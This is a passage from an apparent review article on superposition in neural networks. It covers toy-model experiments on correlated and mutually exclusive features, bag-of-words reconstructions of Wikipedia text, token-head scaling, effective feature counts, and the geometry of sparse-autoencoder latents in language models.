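|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

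This takes two neurons for each feature, so 20 features need 40 neurons without sharing, and the model had 100. At p = 0.3, every neuron served a single feature, and at p = 0.1, a few mixed features slightly. At p = 0.01, the neurons for the most important features were mostly pure, while some others were highly mixed. At p = 0.001, all the neurons were highly mixed. Rare features therefore also lead to shared neurons when a network computes something, although the gain from sharing can't be measured by comparing the model's loss across presence rates, because each rate is a different task.

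Some of the mixed neurons weight their two features unequally. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), and its output is multiplied by 1/2 for feature 1 and by 2 for feature 2. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, it correctly adds 1 to the output for feature 1 but wrongly adds 4 to the output for feature 2. If x₂ is −1 and x₁ is 0, it correctly adds 1 for feature 2 and wrongly adds only 1/4 for feature 1. Nearly all of the interference falls on feature 2. Whenever feature 1 would raise feature 2's output, a second neuron subtracts enough to make the interference negative, and the output ReLU removes it.

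### Correlated features

For correlated features, Elhage and colleagues again form sets, such as fur, ears and eyes. One random draw decides whether the whole set is present, and each member then gets its own value between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The members always occur together, so p and q both equal 1 − S.

How the trained models arrange such features depends on how many dimensions are available. With two sets of two features in two dimensions, the models formed two antipodal pairs, each with one feature from each set, so that members of the same set were at right angles. That alone is modest evidence, because random pairing would give the same result two times out of three. A larger run, with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, is more convincing. The members of each set were again nearly at right angles to each other. If the 20 features had formed ten antipodal pairs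 at random, only about one arrangement in 180 would have had no pair from the same set.

Each set in that run is almost free of superposition on its own, although the layer holds twice as many features as it has dimensions. Interference between the sets matters only when both are present. The blocks of chess and recipe features seemed to need this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it might allow simple methods to work on a narrow range of inputs, but they warn that this would not describe the network's behaviour on all inputs.

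With three sets of two features in two dimensions, the two features in every set can no longer be at right angles. The models arranged the six features in a hexagon, with the two members of each set next to each other. Six independent features do not form a hexagon. The members of a set have a positive overlap, so each raises the other's readout. This does less harm than it would for independent features, because they are always present or absent together. If they pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel each other whenever they were present.

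When there is even less to gain from keeping the two members of a pair apart, the models merge a and b into a single variable, (a + b)/√2, and discard the difference, (a − b)/√2. These are the pair's principal components, which ordinary linear compression would rank first and second. For two values drawn independently between 0 and 1, the sum accounts for seven eighths of the average squared size and the difference for one eighth, so merging loses fairly little.

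Elhage and colleagues followed the change from hexagon to merged pairs by training on the same six features at different presence rates:

| Presence rate (approximate) | Trained arrangement |
|---|---|
| 0.05 and below | Hexagon, with no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| 0.5 and above | Same as linear compression |

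The two members of a pair always occur together, so the conditional probability q/p is 1 in every row. Only how often different pairs occur together changes. The model can use six overlapping directions when pairs are rare, but it has to store fewer things when they are common.

The same two strategies can also occur one after the other in a single training run. With two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, the model first learned roughly the solution that linear compression would give, and later separated the features. The six features often ended up in antipodal pairs, with one feature from each set in every pair. How the model reached this arrangement varied with the starting weights.

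### Anti-correlated features and unequal presence rates

In the main experiment on exclusion, Elhage and colleagues trained several models to represent two sets of two mutually exclusive features in two dimensions. The models stored the two features in each set in opposite directions. All four features are present equally often, so only co-occurrence can explain which ones are opposite each other. If exclusion made no difference, a model that stores features in opposite pairs would pair them this way one time in three.

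How much exclusion adds to the gain from sharing is harder to learn from such runs, because at equal S the members of an exclusive set of k features are also k times rarer than independent or correlated features. Using the error formulas for values between 0 and 1, one can calculate how misleading a comparison at equal S would be for two features in one dimension:

| Features | p | q | Error if one is dropped | Error in opposite directions | Gain from sharing |
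|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, S = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0275 |
| Exclusive, S = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0160 | 0 | 0.0160 |
| Exclusive, S = 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0308 | 0 | 0.0308 |

When features are present equally often, making them mutually exclusive increases the gain from sharing by 12%. At equal S, the gain is about 40% smaller with exclusion, but only because the exclusive features are present half as often, which leaves less error for sharing to remove.

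An experiment could avoid the problem by fixing p and varying q directly from 0 to p. For each pair of features, it would activate both with probability q, each one alone with probability p − q, and neither otherwise. Elhage and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they list as an open question whether superposition can pack anti-correlated features more efficiently. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues base their discussion of correlated features on Elhage and colleagues' paper and the one by Prieto and colleagues, whose synthetic experiments don't vary q at a fixed p either.

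### Twelve features in a cycle

Prieto and colleagues, however, give a case in which exclusion clearly matters and rarity does not. Their synthetic data has twelve binary features, one for each month. For each input, they pick a month and place it on a circle with a little noise. The farther a feature's month is from that point, the less likely the feature is to be present. Neighbouring months therefore often occur together, and opposite months hardly ever do.

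A linear autoencoder and a ReLU autoencoder, both with tied weights, were trained at different widths m. The linear autoencoder always learned the leading principal components, which arrange the month features in a circle. The ReLU autoencoder did the same for m below 6. From m = 6 to m = 10, it instead stored opposite months as antipodal pairs, and at m = 12 every feature had its own dimension.

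Prieto and colleagues describe data made in this way as extremely sparse. With the default settings they list, though, each feature is present on about 36% of inputs, and an average input contains more than four of the twelve. Two opposite months occur together on only about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 12.8% if they were independent. If the twelve-feature runs used those defaults, one can work out why the arrangement changes where it does, leaving out the slight blur:

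| Dimensions | Error of the linear circle | Error of antipodal pairs, other features dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

In a very narrow layer, the circle has the lower error because it captures what neighbouring months have in common, while pairs would leave most months out. At five dimensions the two arrangements have nearly equal error, and the ReLU would improve the circle somewhat. Six dimensions can hold all twelve months as pairs, and the error almost vanishes. Independent features with the same presence rate would gain little from being paired this way. Even with the best bias, six pairs would have an error of 1.17, compared with 1.38 for dropping six features.

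The experiment also qualifies the earlier account of correlated features. In the 2022 runs, linear compression put both features of a correlated pair on the same point. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the data Elhage and colleagues generated, in which all the principal components carry a good deal of variance. In the months data, a few components carry most of the variance, so a narrow layer can keep twelve distinct directions and let related features support each other's readouts. Data built on a figure of eight or a sphere gave similar results. The linear and ReLU models resembled each other in two- and three-dimensional layers but differed in wider ones.

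### Polysemantic neurons in a wide layer

All of these models except the twelve-dimensional one had fewer dimensions than features. In 2024, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with at least as many neurons as features and found that some neurons still came to respond to several features. Shi and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. In their account, the random starting weights happen to put several features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

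Such coincidences are common even in a wide layer. If 20 features each started out nearest to a random one of 100 neurons, the chance that at least two would start nearest to the same neuron would be 87%. This calculation does not involve the presence rate or require a shortage of neurons.

A penalty on hidden activations can also remove superposition, as it does in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. There the model stops storing the less important features, which raises the loss. Lecomte and colleagues' networks had room for all the features, so the penalty had no excess features to remove, and it could hold an accidental arrangement in place.

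Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore not evidence for the compression argument. Shi and colleagues note that recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would support that argument. This is easy to check in a toy model, where the experimenter chose the features, but much harder in a network trained on text.

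## Experiments on real text with known features

Prieto and colleagues replaced the toy model's artificial data with real text but kept the advantage of knowing the features. Their features are words, so how often they are present and how they correlate match ordinary writing.

### Bags of words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles divided into records, each a line or a paragraph. They took its 10,000 most frequent words, excluding prepositions and other common function words, and noted which of these words appeared in each block of 20 consecutive records. Each input is therefore a list of 10,000 zeros and ones (a "bag of words") that ignores word order and repetition.

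The network is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with every word equally important, and the baseline is again a version without ReLU.

Each block has about 1,150 tokens, roughly a third of an average article. Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* gives 103 million training tokens in 28,475 articles, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "wikitext"* gives 1,801,350 training records, or about 57 tokens per record. If word frequencies followed Zipf's law and every word were an independent draw, a block would contain about 480 of the 10,000 words. Real blocks contain fewer because words repeat more within a text than they would in independent draws, but the average presence rate is probably still a few per cent, several times the 0.5 per cent (0.005) that Guo and colleagues used.

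At these rates, independent features would be hard to read back. With 300 words present, 800 dimensions and random directions, the earlier formula np/m gives interference with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while a present word adds only 1 to its own readout. For a layer of this width to read words back reliably, the correlations between them must reduce the interference.

The training and validation data may overlap. Prieto and colleagues used 1,621,198 blocks for training and 180,133 for validation. The total is 19 less than the number of records, which is exactly the number of blocks produced by sliding a 20-record window forward one record at a time. Blocks made this way share 19 of their 20 records with each neighbour. If the researchers split them at random, nearly every validation block has a near-copy in the training set, and the validation figures measure how well the network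 reconstructs these articles rather than new text.

### When interference helps

With independent features, interference is noise. To see how correlation changes this, take the linear network and measure each feature from its average, so that the bias drops out. The readout of feature i is then

x′ᵢ = |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Iᵢ

where Iᵢ is the interference from all other features. If eᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the reconstruction error, rearranging gives

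Iᵢ = (1 − |wᵢ|²) xᵢ − eᵢ

The best linear network projects the data onto its m leading principal components. If the features' covariance matrix has rank m or less, this projection loses no information, so eᵢ is zero and the interference equals (1 − |wᵢ|²) xᵢ. The feature's own short direction recovers only |wᵢ|² xᵢ, and the interference supplies exactly the rest. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

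Suppose the surnames of the four Beatles always appear together, and a layer stores them in one dimension with a weight of 1/2 each. The readout of every surname is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4. When all four are present, each surname contributes a quarter to its own readout and the other three contribute the rest, so every readout is 1.

If one surname appears alone, all four outputs are 1/4, which is too low for the surname that is present and too high for the others. A ReLU and a negative bias can remove the false outputs for the absent surnames. If each direction has a squared length of 1/3 and the bias is −1/3, all four outputs are still 1 when the surnames appear together, and all are 0 when only one is present. The layer then fails to reconstruct a lone surname, but this adds little to the average error if lone surnames are rare.

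Real text is between these extremes. A fairly small number of principal components account for most, but not all, of the variance in word data, so some error remains. Constructive interference can then do most of the reconstruction while ReLU and the bias remove false positives.

Weight decay favours the constructive solution because its weights are smaller. If a network relies on ReLU to filter out interference, each stored feature needs a direction of length about 1 to preserve its signal, so the squared lengths of d features add up to about d. For a projection onto m dimensions, the squared lengths add up to m, because they are the diagonal entries of the projection matrix WᵀW, and these sum to its rank. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for the network that relies on ReLU and 200 for the projection.

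This comparison assumes that both solutions represent every word. A network can also drop words, which needs no weight. A projection is only worth using if the data is close enough to low rank to keep the error acceptable. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

Two arrangements that look the same can need very different weights. Projecting twelve features onto a circle takes a total squared length of 2. The earlier code for twelve mutually exclusive features also placed them on a circle, but it needed about 90 because it had to separate neighbouring features instead of letting them reinforce each other.

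Some of the overlap between related words may result from tying the autoencoder's weights. With tied weights, "December" can raise the readout of "Christmas" only if their directions overlap, whereas a decoder with its own weights could predict one word from the other without any overlap. Prieto and colleagues list untied autoencoders as future work.

### Words that depend on their context

The clearest evidence for constructive interference comes from comparing a word on its own with the same word in context. If other words only added noise, the network would reconstruct a word best when it was the only word in the input.

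"Beatles", by contrast, is reconstructed better in 81% of the validation samples that contain it than when it is the only word in the input. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames all have an R² above 0.5 on the validation data, but close to zero when each word appears alone. Related words raise the readout for "Beatles", and when they appear without it, the negative bias and ReLU keep the output low.

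"Christmas" is more frequent and has a longer direction, so the network reconstructs it at about 0.2 even on its own. Words such as "December" and "Day" bring it closer to 1, and context again helps in 81% of samples. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't make the network falsely detect "Christmas". "Mbar", a unit of air pressure, depends on context even more. Context improves its reconstruction in every validation sample that contains it, and the network can't reconstruct it in unusual contexts.

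These results leave some doubt about what the layer stores. The shared direction for "Beatles" and the surnames could be a single feature, "this passage is about the Beatles", from which the decoder guesses the individual words. There are then more features than dimensions if we count words, but there may be far fewer if we count topics. The experiment can't settle this because its list of known features contains only words, not topics, phrases or grammatical roles.

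### How many words the layer recovers

Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words linear and non-linear decoders could recover, with an R² of at least 0.5, from a network with m = 800. The linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, which therefore count as being in linear superposition. The non-linear decoder recovered another 4,073 that the linear one could not. Together that is 4,595 words in 800 dimensions, or 5.7 per dimension, compared with the two per dimension that antipodal pairs allow. Presumably neither decoder recovered the remaining 5,405 words.

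The threshold is generous, since it lets half of a word's variance go unexplained. It also equals the R² that a linear decoder reaches on an antipodal pair of independent features, the standard example of a code that needs ReLU. A small positive or negative correlation can therefore determine how such a pair is classified.

The 522 words in linear superposition are not necessarily cases of constructive interference either. The definition requires only that a word's direction is not exactly perpendicular to all the others, and hardly any direction will be exactly perpendicular after training on real data. Since 522 is less than 800, the layer has room to give each of these words nearly a whole dimension, and frequent words would benefit most. The count fits the theory that common features get more capacity, but it doesn't measure how much they help one another.

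### Months, clusters and numerals

In these blocks, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". The correlations between the months are cyclic, and the first two principal components of the month data arrange the months in a circle. At m = 1,000, the ReLU network's directions for the months form the same circle. A linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions are at right angles.

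Unless the correlations between the twelve months are well above 0.5, the months need more than two dimensions, and the circle is only the part of the arrangement in which they differ most. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, for example, each dimension removed from the twelve would lower the average R² by about 0.04, so an R² of 0.98 would require all twelve. The pictures also suggest more than two dimensions, since a third principal component adds a wave to the circle.

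Other words form clusters. At m = 200, a two-dimensional map of the directions of the 4,000 most frequent words shows distinct groups, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The groups fade as the layer widens to 800 dimensions but return with weight decay. The argument from weight norms predicts this, since a narrow layer and a penalty on weights both favour shared directions. Other mapping methods give similar clusters.

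Words can form sensible clusters even when the network can't recover them. Prieto and colleagues separately mapped the words with an R² below 0.3, and these also formed clusters. In the 200-dimensional network, the science words divide into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network reconstructs many of them only partly. A layer can store the fact that a passage is about astronomy without storing which astronomical words it contains. Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, words that no decoder can recover are not in superposition, even if they form clusters.

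Different groups of words also separate at different widths. The researchers measured the total overlap within two groups, the months and the first ten Roman numerals. In a narrow layer, both groups are arranged in order. As the layer widens, the months become nearly orthogonal first, while the rarer numerals still overlap in an ordered pattern. Frequent words cause more error when the layer represents them badly, so it makes sense that they get their own dimensions sooner.

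The appendix contains a replication on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with 10,000 words and non-overlapping blocks of 10 records. Clusters and an ordered circle appear again, though the text describes a circle of months and the caption describes one of weekdays. The appendix gives no new R² values or counts of recovered words, so it replicates only the geometry.

A small transformer with two layers and 768 dimensions also produced clusters and a month circle. At each position, it had to list every word that had appeared in the text so far. That task is almost the same as reconstructing a bag of words, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of the choice of network than about ordinary language modelling.

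### How the length of text changes the correlations

Month names, like "dog" and "leash", are mutually exclusive at a single word position but positively correlated over a longer text. Prieto and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from how they build their inputs.

Suppose "January" and "February" each make up one word in 5,000. At a single word position, the probability p that a given one of them appears is 0.0002, and the probability q that both appear is zero. In a block of 1,150 words, independent draws would give p = 0.21 and q = 0.042. In real text, passages that mention one month tend to mention neighbouring months, so q is higher than 0.042.

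The best way to store the two words depends on what the layer represents. If it represents only the current word, storing "January" opposite "February" causes no error. If it represents the whole passage, opposite directions cause an error whenever both words appear. By the earlier calculation for one dimension, a shared direction is better than opposite ones when more than a third of the passages that mention January also mention February. A language model may need features for both the current word and the whole passage in the same layer, so it has no single correlation between "January" and "February" to adapt to.

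Older work on word meaning describes the effect of window size. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) notes that two words tend to co-occur less as the window gets narrower. According to *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings* (2020), vectors learned from small windows group words by function, while those learned from large windows group them by topic. Words with the same function, such as the names of months, compete for the same position because they can often replace one another.

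Prieto and colleagues found that when they lengthened the blocks of text, they needed fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance, even though the average block contained more words. A linear decoder could also reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. If words were independent, longer blocks should make it harder for them to share dimensions, because each word would appear in more blocks. But longer passages also have a stronger common structure, which the network can use through constructive interference.

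The month circle does not depend on the months being anti-correlated. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived it in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* for word embeddings, vectors that a simple model learns from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They counted pairs within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia. If the co-occurrence of two months, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, the principal components of the months' vectors are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest pair of waves traces a circle, and the faster ones add ripples like the wave in the third component.

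Those waves arise because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, so making every pair of months rarer by the same amount, relative to chance, would leave them unchanged. At a single word position, no two months can occur together, so co-occurrence gives no reason to put January next to February, and exclusion alone would not produce a circle in calendar order.

The circle doesn't require the months to occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set all the co-occurrences between months to the level expected by chance and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words preserve the circle, since "ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words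 from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Correlations among the twelve months alone can therefore fail to explain why their directions overlap. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from shifts in time to other kinds of symmetry, and derives both the month circle and the circle of fifths for musical chords.

### Circles without correlated features

A network can also form a circle because its task requires calculating with an angle. The two cases differ in whether the features are presence-coding, such as "mentions January", or value-coding, such as a map coordinate. One can interpret a doubled activation for "mentions January" as stronger evidence for the same property, but doubling a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, which isn't the cosine of any angle.

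The map network of Prieto and colleagues, described earlier, computes with value-coding features, namely the coordinates of American cities. Each pair of cities appeared just once in the data, so no city appeared with nearby cities more often than with distant ones. Co-occurrence therefore can't explain why the embeddings contain a map.

The second example is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. It learns a vector with 100 entries for each number and passes the two vectors through three hidden layers. Again, each pair appears only once. In each input position, each of the 113 numbers excludes all the others equally, so co-occurrence gives no reason to put the vector for 5 near the vector for 6.

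The trained network nevertheless arranges the numbers in circles, representing each as the sines and cosines of angles proportional to it. This suits the task because adding two numbers adds their angles, and angles repeat after a full turn just as remainders repeat after 113. When the researchers kept only the sine and cosine directions and replaced the other dimensions, more than 90% of the total, with their averages, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed only the sine and cosine directions, accuracy fell to 3%, close to the 0.9% expected from guessing.

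Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This works for modular addition, where co-occurrence has no cyclic pattern, and for the bag-of-words networks, whose task involves no arithmetic. It is less conclusive for a language model, because months have cyclic co-occurrence in its training text and the model could also use an angle to answer questions such as "what is five months after November?" A match then shows only that the co-occurrence statistics could have produced the circle. Testing whether the model calculates with the angle requires an intervention like those on the map and addition networks.

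## Observations of trained language models

The words in a bag-of-words network are known in advance, but nobody has a list of a language model's features. Researchers use stand-ins for them, such as tokens, or estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If the argument about rarity and co-occurrence applies to language models, four things should be true:

1. A layer has more recoverable features than dimensions.
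2. Frequent features have more room, meaning longer directions or smaller overlaps.
3. Features that occur together are at right angles, or overlap positively if the layer is short of space.
4. Features that exclude each other share directions heavily, for example by pointing in opposite directions.

Only a clearly negative overlap would contradict the prediction about features that occur together. The prediction about features that exclude each other is stricter, but there is much less evidence on it.

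### Tokens in the output layer

Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the language model head, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden vector into predictions. The matrix has one row per token, and a larger inner product between the hidden vector and a row gives that token a higher predicted probability. They compared the heads of four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and GPT-2 (four sizes).

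In every model, even the shortest row was clearly longer than zero. Every token therefore has a direction, although tokens far outnumber dimensions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are in strong superposition. After scaling all rows to length 1, they also found that the mean squared overlap between rows falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They did not fit a line to the data, which were noisy.

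Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and even the best arrangement of so many directions has only a slightly lower one. The measurement therefore shows that the rows don't crowd into a small part of the space, but not that training has arranged them to limit interference. Squaring removes the sign, so we can't tell from the average which tokens point in similar directions and which in opposite ones.

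The loss gives more information. Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

where C and a are the same for all models, and L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. L₀ covers whatever doesn't depend on size, such as the uncertainty of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width nearly halves the part of the loss that depends on it. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

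Token frequencies, which roughly followed Zipf's law in samples of a million tokens, help to interpret this number. If a model of width m stored only the m most frequent of 50,000 such tokens, its loss would be proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which is about 40% at a width of 512 and 22% at 4,096. This eightfold increase in width would reduce the loss by less than half, whereas an exponent of 0.91 implies that it falls by a factor of 6.6. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the exponent was near 1 when the model represented all features with overlaps, unless feature frequencies fell off much more steeply than token frequencies do. The average number of features present changed the size of the loss but not the exponent.

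Wider language models also tend to be deeper, so the fit can't show that the whole improvement comes from the head. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss from processing in the other layers falls at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier model that predicts the same exponent because many noisy parameters do the same job and their errors average out. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the head but don't identify what makes loss fall with width in the rest of the network.

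The head is also an unusual test of the sparsity argument. Only one token can come next, so the tokens are mutually exclusive, and a few dimensions can represent many exclusive features even if those features are common. Guo and colleagues found that as their toy model widens, it goes from representing some features to representing all of them at a width roughly proportional to the number present at once. Their features are independent, but if a similar rule holds for exclusive ones, even a narrow head should be able to represent every token.

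The vectors for mutually exclusive tokens need not point in opposite directions, either. Both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", so a model that predicts text needs a hidden vector that makes both probable. Liu and colleagues expect this to pull the vectors for such tokens closer together. This does not apply to a reconstruction model, because its input always shows which of the exclusive features is present.

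The clearest evidence that frequent features have more room again comes from the toy model. Its most frequent features had directions longer than 1 and small overlaps, while the rarer ones had shorter directions and overlapped more. At width m, about m²/2 features can have small overlaps of this kind. For a width of 512, that is about 131,000 features, more than the vocabulary of many models, so rare tokens need not be crowded in a real head.

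### Counting effective features

Layers inside the model represent more than tokens, and Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how much more. They run an SAE on a layer, add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. If sᵢ is the resulting share of latent i, the number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ

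H is the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, but shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give only about 2.6. Latents that are rarely or weakly active therefore count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and Bereska and colleagues interpret any value above 1 as compression that causes interference.

In 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons, the SAE-based values had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. The researchers then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, using SAEs that others had trained. The model's MLP layers, which are its blocks of ordinary neurons, had the most effective features and its attention layers the fewest. The count peaked in an early MLP layer, fell in the middle of the network and rose again before the end. For the peak layer, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective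 features out of 21,000 active latents, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per neuron. The lower count would be about 11 per neuron, which is still far above one.

Small transformers trained to reverse or sort short sequences, two tasks without sparse features, had at most one effective feature per neuron. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in these models, the number of effective features fell with it, and performance eventually collapsed. They suggest that such tasks need the same features on every input, so sharing dimensions would cause constant interference. This fits the compression argument, though they did not vary the presence rate to test it.

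The measure can't distinguish features that never occur together from independent ones, because it uses only each latent's total activation. Twelve equally active features give F = 12 in both cases. The number of effective features per neuron can also exceed 1 without any overlap between variables. If each of 100 neurons carries one quantity that is positive as often as negative, an SAE whose latents can't be negative needs 200 latents to represent them, which gives two effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the counts to compare networks, not as literal numbers of features. The count also kept growing with the size of the SAE when the sparsity penalty was weak, while a stronger penalty made it level off.

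Researchers choose an SAE's size, so a large SAE doesn't by itself show that a layer contains many features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Their evidence for many features is that most of the 4,096 latents they studied closely, eight per neuron, had an understandable meaning, and that together these explained a substantial part of what the layer does. But Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Good scores therefore don't guarantee that the latents match the model's own features.

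The true number of features could be much larger than any SAE has found. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an SAE with 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Anthropic's model Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Chris Olah, who wrote this part, estimates that there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, and so at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. He calls the missing features the dark matter of neural networks. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can store a fact in its weights without having a separate direction for it in any one layer.

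### Clusters and circles

SAE latents form clusters. If overlap only added noise, a layer would do best to spread its directions as evenly as possible, and related features would be no closer together than unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues mapped the latents of a small and a larger SAE together so that readers could explore their neighbourhoods. They also described feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one.

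*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes SAE latents from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and a county near San Francisco, and farther from latents for tourist attractions elsewhere. A latent for San Francisco in an SAE with a million latents corresponds to two in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million. The larger SAEs also have a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest SAE, so not all the new latents are fragments of the smallest SAE's latents.

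*Llama Scope* (2024) examined SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B in the same way. The researchers chose a latent for harmful historical events and collected the 36 nearest latents from three SAEs. All 36 concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. This is one hand-picked neighbourhood, and the paper warns that the cosine between two directions (their overlap after scaling both to length 1) doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning.

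*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compared latents that respond to informal language in several languages with a random sample of latents. The informal-language latents were closer to each other than to the random ones, which had an average cosine with one another of 0.0007 at layer 9 and 0.0014 at layer 20. The typical pair is therefore close to a right angle, as expected if most directions were spread evenly, while some related latents overlap a good deal more.

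In the bag-of-words networks, such clusters arose because related words strengthened each other's readouts. Language models may cluster features for the same reason, but clusters of SAE latents could also come from feature splitting. If the model represents San Francisco with one direction and the SAE splits it into eleven latents, those latents will be close together even though the model has only one feature.

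Work by Joshua Engels and others shows that language models arrange some concepts of time in circles, which fit the idea of evenly spread directions even less well. Bereska and colleagues cite this work as evidence against the assumption that every feature is a single direction. Anthropic responded that a feature can have several dimensions and still behave linearly, as long as features can be added together and a feature's strength corresponds to its distance from zero. One sign of such a feature would be continuity, for example if a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

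The vectors for neighbouring points on a circle are nearly parallel, so a model that has to tell them apart needs some way to separate them. Anthropic suggests that it may bend the circle through further dimensions. Variation beyond the first two principal components, like the extra waves in the month circle, could then be essential even though it looks like noise.

An SAE may represent one circle with many latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares this to place cells in the hippocampus, each of which is active when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. If the latents work similarly, each would cover a short stretch of the circle. Latents for opposite stretches would never be active together and would point in opposite directions. Mutually exclusive features are predicted to show the same pattern, but here it could come from a single angle stored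 in two dimensions.

### Co-activation compared with direction

A direct test would measure how often two latents are active together and compare that with the angle between their directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither quantity determines the other, even when an SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. For example, an SAE can split one feature between two latents that have a cosine of 1 but are never active together, because each is active on a different half of the inputs. Two latents at right angles can also be active on exactly the same inputs. Any relation between co-activation and angle is therefore an empirical finding about the model or the SAE's training.

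*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found such a relation in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers recorded which latents at layer 12 were active within the same block of 256 tokens and grouped those that often occurred together into "lobes". These lobes corresponded to regions in the space of directions. The match was best when they measured co-occurrence with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two binary variables. One lobe was most active on chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, another on scientific papers. As a control, they repeated part of the analysis with random directions in place of the SAE's own.

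Latents that are active in the same 256-token blocks tend to lie in the same region, which fits the prediction of positive overlap. But two latents can be active in the same block without ever being active on the same token, and the layer only has to represent the features of one token position at a time. The result therefore provides little evidence about interference between features in the same hidden vector.

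*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models trained on gene activity in single cells. It found clear groups of latents that were active together, but the groups did not stand out on a map of the latents' directions, and the average cosine between directions was 0.0007. These aren't language models, but they show that latents can be strongly co-active without having overlapping directions. The theory is consistent with both overlapping and orthogonal directions for co-occurring features, so neither result counts against it.

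Word prefixes come closer to a test of exclusion, because a word that begins with "ab" can't also begin with "ad". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the cosines between 22 latents for words beginning with "a" and various second letters, in two SAEs for a Gemini model. The median cosine was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The paper was not designed to test exclusion, and it is only an inference that most of these latents are exclusive.

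Neither median suggests that the latents point in opposite directions, but some of them still could. If the 22 latents formed eleven antipodal pairs at right angles to one another, 11 of the 231 possible pairs would have a cosine of −1 and the other 220 would have a cosine of 0, so the median would be 0. A large group of directions can't all be opposite to one another, because the average pairwise cosine among 22 directions can't be lower than −1/21, or about −0.05. The positive median in the smaller SAE looks more like the result of latents clustering around a similar direction, perhaps because they all share a component for "begins with a".

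### Latents in opposite directions

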